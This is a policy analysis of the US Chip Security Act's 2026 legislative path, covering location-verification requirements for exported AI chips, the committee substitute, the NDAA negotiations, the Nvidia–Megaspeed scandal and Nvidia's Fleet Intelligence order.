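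Huizenga also cited the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended exploring location verification on advanced AI chips. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he said that the bill "directly supports" the plan's recommendations and had benefited from the administration's technical assistance. The plan made the idea easier to defend politically, but exploring a technology is a much weaker commitment than requiring it, and agencies often give technical help on bills they have not endorsed.

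On 26 March, the committee approved the substitute 42–0. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but the action line in Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026) records a roll call. Seven of the 14 roll-call votes it lists for that meeting were unanimous, so the result is better evidence that no member openly opposed the substitute than that members were unusually enthusiastic about it.

### What changed between the two texts

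| | As introduced, May 2025 | Committee substitute, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods listed | None; the product must carry a mechanism for location verification | Options including on-site audits, attestations and location trackers |
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Deadline for assessing further mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
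| Further mechanisms | Commerce "shall" require those it finds appropriate | Commerce "may" require them |
| What triggers a report | "Credible information" of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted |
| Who must give Commerce information on request | Holders of a licence or other authorisation | Also companies that need no licence |

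Most of these changes favour the industry, but the last would let Commerce ask companies that supplied chips without needing a licence, as Megaspeed's suppliers did, where the chips went.

If Congress had enacted the introduced text in late December 2026, Commerce would have had to require location verification by late June 2027 and finish its assessment by late December 2027. Any further mechanisms it found appropriate would have become compulsory by late December 2029. Under the substitute, Commerce would have until late December 2027 to impose the first requirement and until late December 2028 to finish the assessment. It would have no deadline for requiring anything more.

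If smuggling continued at the average rate in Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025, smugglers would take nearly 120,000 chips into China during the extra six months before the first requirement, though earlier location checks would have stopped only some of them.

### How much an exporter must know

The introduced bill let an exporter avoid having to report problems by never looking for them. If a chip has a working location check, the substitute requires the exporter to report when the check fails to show that the chip is where it should be, even if the exporter doesn't suspect smuggling.

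Suppose the server licensed for Malaysia replies to a landmark in Singapore too slowly to rule out that it is in Shenzhen. Under the old test, the exporter could reasonably have said that a slow reply was not credible information that the chip had been diverted. Under the new test, the check has failed to confirm that the chip was not diverted, so the exporter would have to report it unless Commerce's rules allowed time for another attempt. BIS would receive reports of many more smuggled chips, but also of many chips that were only on slow networks, and it would have perhaps ten extra employees to tell them apart.

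The new trigger also has a gap that the old one did not. Suppose the exporter's check is a yearly audit, which a server passed in January, and in March a technician in Shenzhen calls about a machine with the same serial number. The call is credible information, but no mechanism has failed, so the substitute, read literally, would not require a report until the next audit, and a good enough dummy server might pass that one too. Requiring a report after either credible information or a failed mechanism would close the gap. The change of trigger may have come late, since FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged members to support the bill, still described the "credible information" test on the day before the vote.

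Letting exporters choose the method makes this worse. A ping can fail on any day, but an audit can fail only when someone visits, and an owner's attestation will rarely fail because the owner writes it. So an exporter that wanted to file as few reports as possible would choose the weakest check that Commerce accepted.

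## April to December 2026: the attempt to pass the bill inside the annual defence bill

The committee's 42–0 vote sent the bill to the full House, but Cotton's version, which had gone to the Senate Banking Committee, still had to pass the Senate. The Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott (Republican, South Carolina), first signalled his support on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The bill could also pass as part of the annual defence bill, the NDAA.

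Congress has passed a defence bill (the NDAA) every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A measure attached to it needs no separate floor time, and a president who dislikes the measure has to veto the whole bill to stop it. But leaders settle the final text in private and can drop a measure without a recorded vote. In 2025, Nvidia lobbied with White House backing against another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, and it was dropped from the defence package. Huizenga's amendment on location checks failed the same year.

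Senators propose far more amendments to the NDAA than they have time to debate. The senators managing the bill on the floor, normally the Armed Services Committee's chairman and its senior minority member, therefore combine the amendments they accept into a single large one, called a manager's amendment. Inclusion shows that senior senators accept a measure, but the measure advances only if the Senate takes up the defence bill and adopts the manager's amendment.

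### Three chip bills in one package

In mid-July 2026, the Senate manager's amendment to the annual defence bill was set to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to match US restrictions on chipmaking equipment, after which the US would apply its own controls to their companies.

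The Overwatch Act also includes language against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres, which location checks cannot detect.

Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, led the push to put the bills in the NDAA. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to include Cotton's bill, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

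Warren later said the Chip Security Act meant that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". This overstates the bill, which covers only advanced chips and might allow audits instead of tags.

The manager's amendment soon stalled along with the defence bill. Democrats helped cause the delay on 14 July by voting against starting debate on the NDAA, because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. By 23 September, Roll Call reported that the bill was stuck until after the November elections. Warren and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, used Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week to press Republicans for votes on the chip bills.

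By 15 October the House had passed its NDAA, while the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether the House-passed text, numbered H.R. 8800 on the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page, contained the Chip Security Act. Press reports placed the Act in the Senate's package, and Roll Call's account of its progress in the House mentions only the committee vote.

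### Objections from industry and Beijing

On 3 September, industry groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council asked congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out of the NDAA. The council's members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. In a letter quoted by Roll Call, the groups warned that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology would do harm by reinforcing a belief abroad that US products can't be trusted. By this argument, even a cheap, accurate and secure location check could do damage, so technical improvements would not satisfy the groups.

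Roll Call, citing Axios, reported that the AI company Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's lobbying against the chip bills. Others objected to using the defence bill to pass them. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, called for a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

In July, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, had rejected the insertion of "negative content about China" into the defence bill and warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The supply-chain objection applies to the MATCH Act, which could cut Chinese factories off from foreign equipment. It is a weak argument against the Chip Security Act, which would help the US find chips that have already reached China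 illegally but would not ban any lawful sale.

### The Megaspeed scandal

The defence bill came back to Congress after the elections, during a scandal about Nvidia and Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation over its purchases of Nvidia chips. Reports said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and that US intelligence officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) says he told senators that he had never believed she was a Chinese agent and had given her no confidential information.

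Huang's disclosure about Nvidia's inspections was more important for the bill. He said that the company stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after visits to Megaspeed's data centres. He told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment. According to the CBS News report *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*, he also testified that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

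Both statements can be true, since an owner might have other reasons for keeping visitors away from a server. But whether an exporter would have to report such a case depends on what the bill says triggers a report. Under the introduced bill, an exporter in Nvidia's position could have argued that an impression was not "credible information" of diversion. Under the committee substitute, an audit that could not reach the machines would have failed to confirm that the chips were still there, and an exporter with a duty to report would have had to tell BIS.

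### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence order

On 30 November, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Huang told the senators that the software helps locate Nvidia's chips and detect smuggling. Faisal adds that it can track processors for US government audits.

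It is unclear how many chips run the software and how it locates them. Fleet Intelligence is a form of ping-based verification if Nvidia times the chips' replies, but if it relies on a network address or on what the operator enters, it is closer to an owner's attestation and much easier to fake.

The order also leaves out many buyers because they are not neoclouds. These include universities, which C4ADS identified as a smuggling route, and companies that run their own data centres.

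A condition in a supplier's contract also differs from a legal duty:

- **Who is bound.** Nvidia can stop supplying a neocloud that removes the software, or sue it, but someone who later buys the servers second-hand has promised Nvidia nothing. AMD and other competitors don't have to impose the same condition. The bill would apply to covered chips whoever made or sold them.
- **Who can change it.** Nvidia could exempt a large customer or drop the condition once public attention has moved on. An exporter could not exempt itself from a rule made by Commerce.
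- **Who learns of a problem.** A contract can let Nvidia keep a suspicious result to itself, unless it has some other duty to disclose it. The bill would require exporters to report certain results to BIS.

But the contract has some advantages over the bill. Nvidia can enforce it without waiting for a regulation, whereas the committee substitute would give Commerce a year to impose its first requirement. Nvidia could also refuse to sell a customer more chips until the customer had installed the software on the chips it already owned, while the bill would not apply to chips already abroad until they moved again.

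The order undermines some of the industry's objections. Nvidia is unlikely to require its customers to use software it thought unworkable. This fits Foster's account, reported by Newsroom America, that the company privately considered chip tracking feasible. The order also makes it harder to argue that location checks would drive buyers away, because many foreign customers will now face them whether or not Congress acts. The industry groups could still reply, as DQIndia did, that a government mandate is different, but this distinction is less clear when the software can be used for US government audits.

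Commerce might accept Fleet Intelligence as a way to comply with the Act. If so, the Act would mainly make an existing condition permanent for Nvidia's neocloud customers, and it would affect everyone else more.

### Huang's testimony and Scott's endorsement

In 2025, Huang had said there was "no evidence" of AI chip smuggling to China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Banking Committee that he regretfully believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and CBS News reported that he had "great confidence" in Nvidia's customers.

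If Huang is right on both points, the smuggling happens after Nvidia's own sale, once server makers, distributors or resellers have the hardware. He gave a similar explanation to the committee, saying that "the supply chain is very complicated", according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). This is a good argument for location checks, because a chip that can respond to a ping can still do so several sales later, when a company that vets only its direct customers has lost track of it.

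Huang accepts that smuggling happens, but his position on the Chip Security Act remains unclear. The closest thing to an endorsement in reports of the hearing is an exchange with Banks, who said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang answered that he did not recall the comment. Banks was talking about his own export legislation, so the exchange is weak evidence of whether Huang would accept mandatory location checks.

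Scott agreed to attach all three bills to the NDAA shortly before he opened the hearing. Huang's public testimony therefore can't have persuaded him, though the scandal that led to it may have. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures.

In his opening statement, Scott listed smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways of getting around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Chip Security Act would help against smuggling, including when an intermediary moves the chips on to China, but not against remote access.

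### What the negotiated text might require

Congressional leaders had not released the negotiated defence bill by 4 December, when Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported that it could appear within days. Only short descriptions of its chip-tracking provisions were public, and they do not show whether negotiators started from Cotton's bill, which Wicker had agreed to include, or from the House committee's substitute.

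| | Cotton's bill | Committee substitute | Negotiated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require | Location verification built into the product | A mechanism to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted; audits and inventories can qualify | "Location tracking or inventory monitoring", in Faisal's words |
| First deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | Unknown |
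| What exporters must report | Credible information of diversion or tampering | A mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Unknown |

The phrase "inventory monitoring" suggests that negotiators followed the substitute, or at least adopted its flexibility, because Cotton's original text would not have let a company comply by counting its servers. But the phrase comes from a news report and may not match the wording of the law. It also doesn't show whether the final version keeps the substitute's longer deadline or its reporting test.

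Rehman quotes two other phrases from the substitute that would matter if they survived. The mechanism would have to show whether a chip has been diverted to "destinations of concern", but not the chip's exact location, which suits checks based on pings. The requirement would also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", so Commerce could accept weaker checks where stronger ones were difficult, such as in air-gapped data centres.

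The negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, from servicing restricted equipment in China. The softened version would instead require them to get US permission. The negotiators may have made similar concessions on chip tracking.

Including the bill in an agreed package is a much bigger step than committee approval, but the House and Senate would still have to approve the same final text, and the president would then have to sign it or Congress override a veto. No report up to 4 December shows that either chamber had voted on the negotiated bill.

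### The White House

The administration had not stated a view on the three measures in July, and as of 3 December President Trump had not publicly backed them. When Schumer accused Trump in September of negotiating away export controls, White House spokesperson Kush Desai defended the administration's enforcement record. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US needed no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

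Bessent's comment is mainly a problem for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block licences that the administration wanted to grant. The Chip Security Act leaves licensing decisions with Commerce and fits the administration's plan to explore location verification, so Trump has less reason to oppose it. If the White House objected only to the Overwatch Act, negotiators could remove it and keep the location checks, because neither bill depends on the other.

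During the hearing, Trump wrote on social media that the federal investigation of Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", but the post was not about the bills. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would write the location rules, is due to appear before the Banking Committee on 17 December. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not come.
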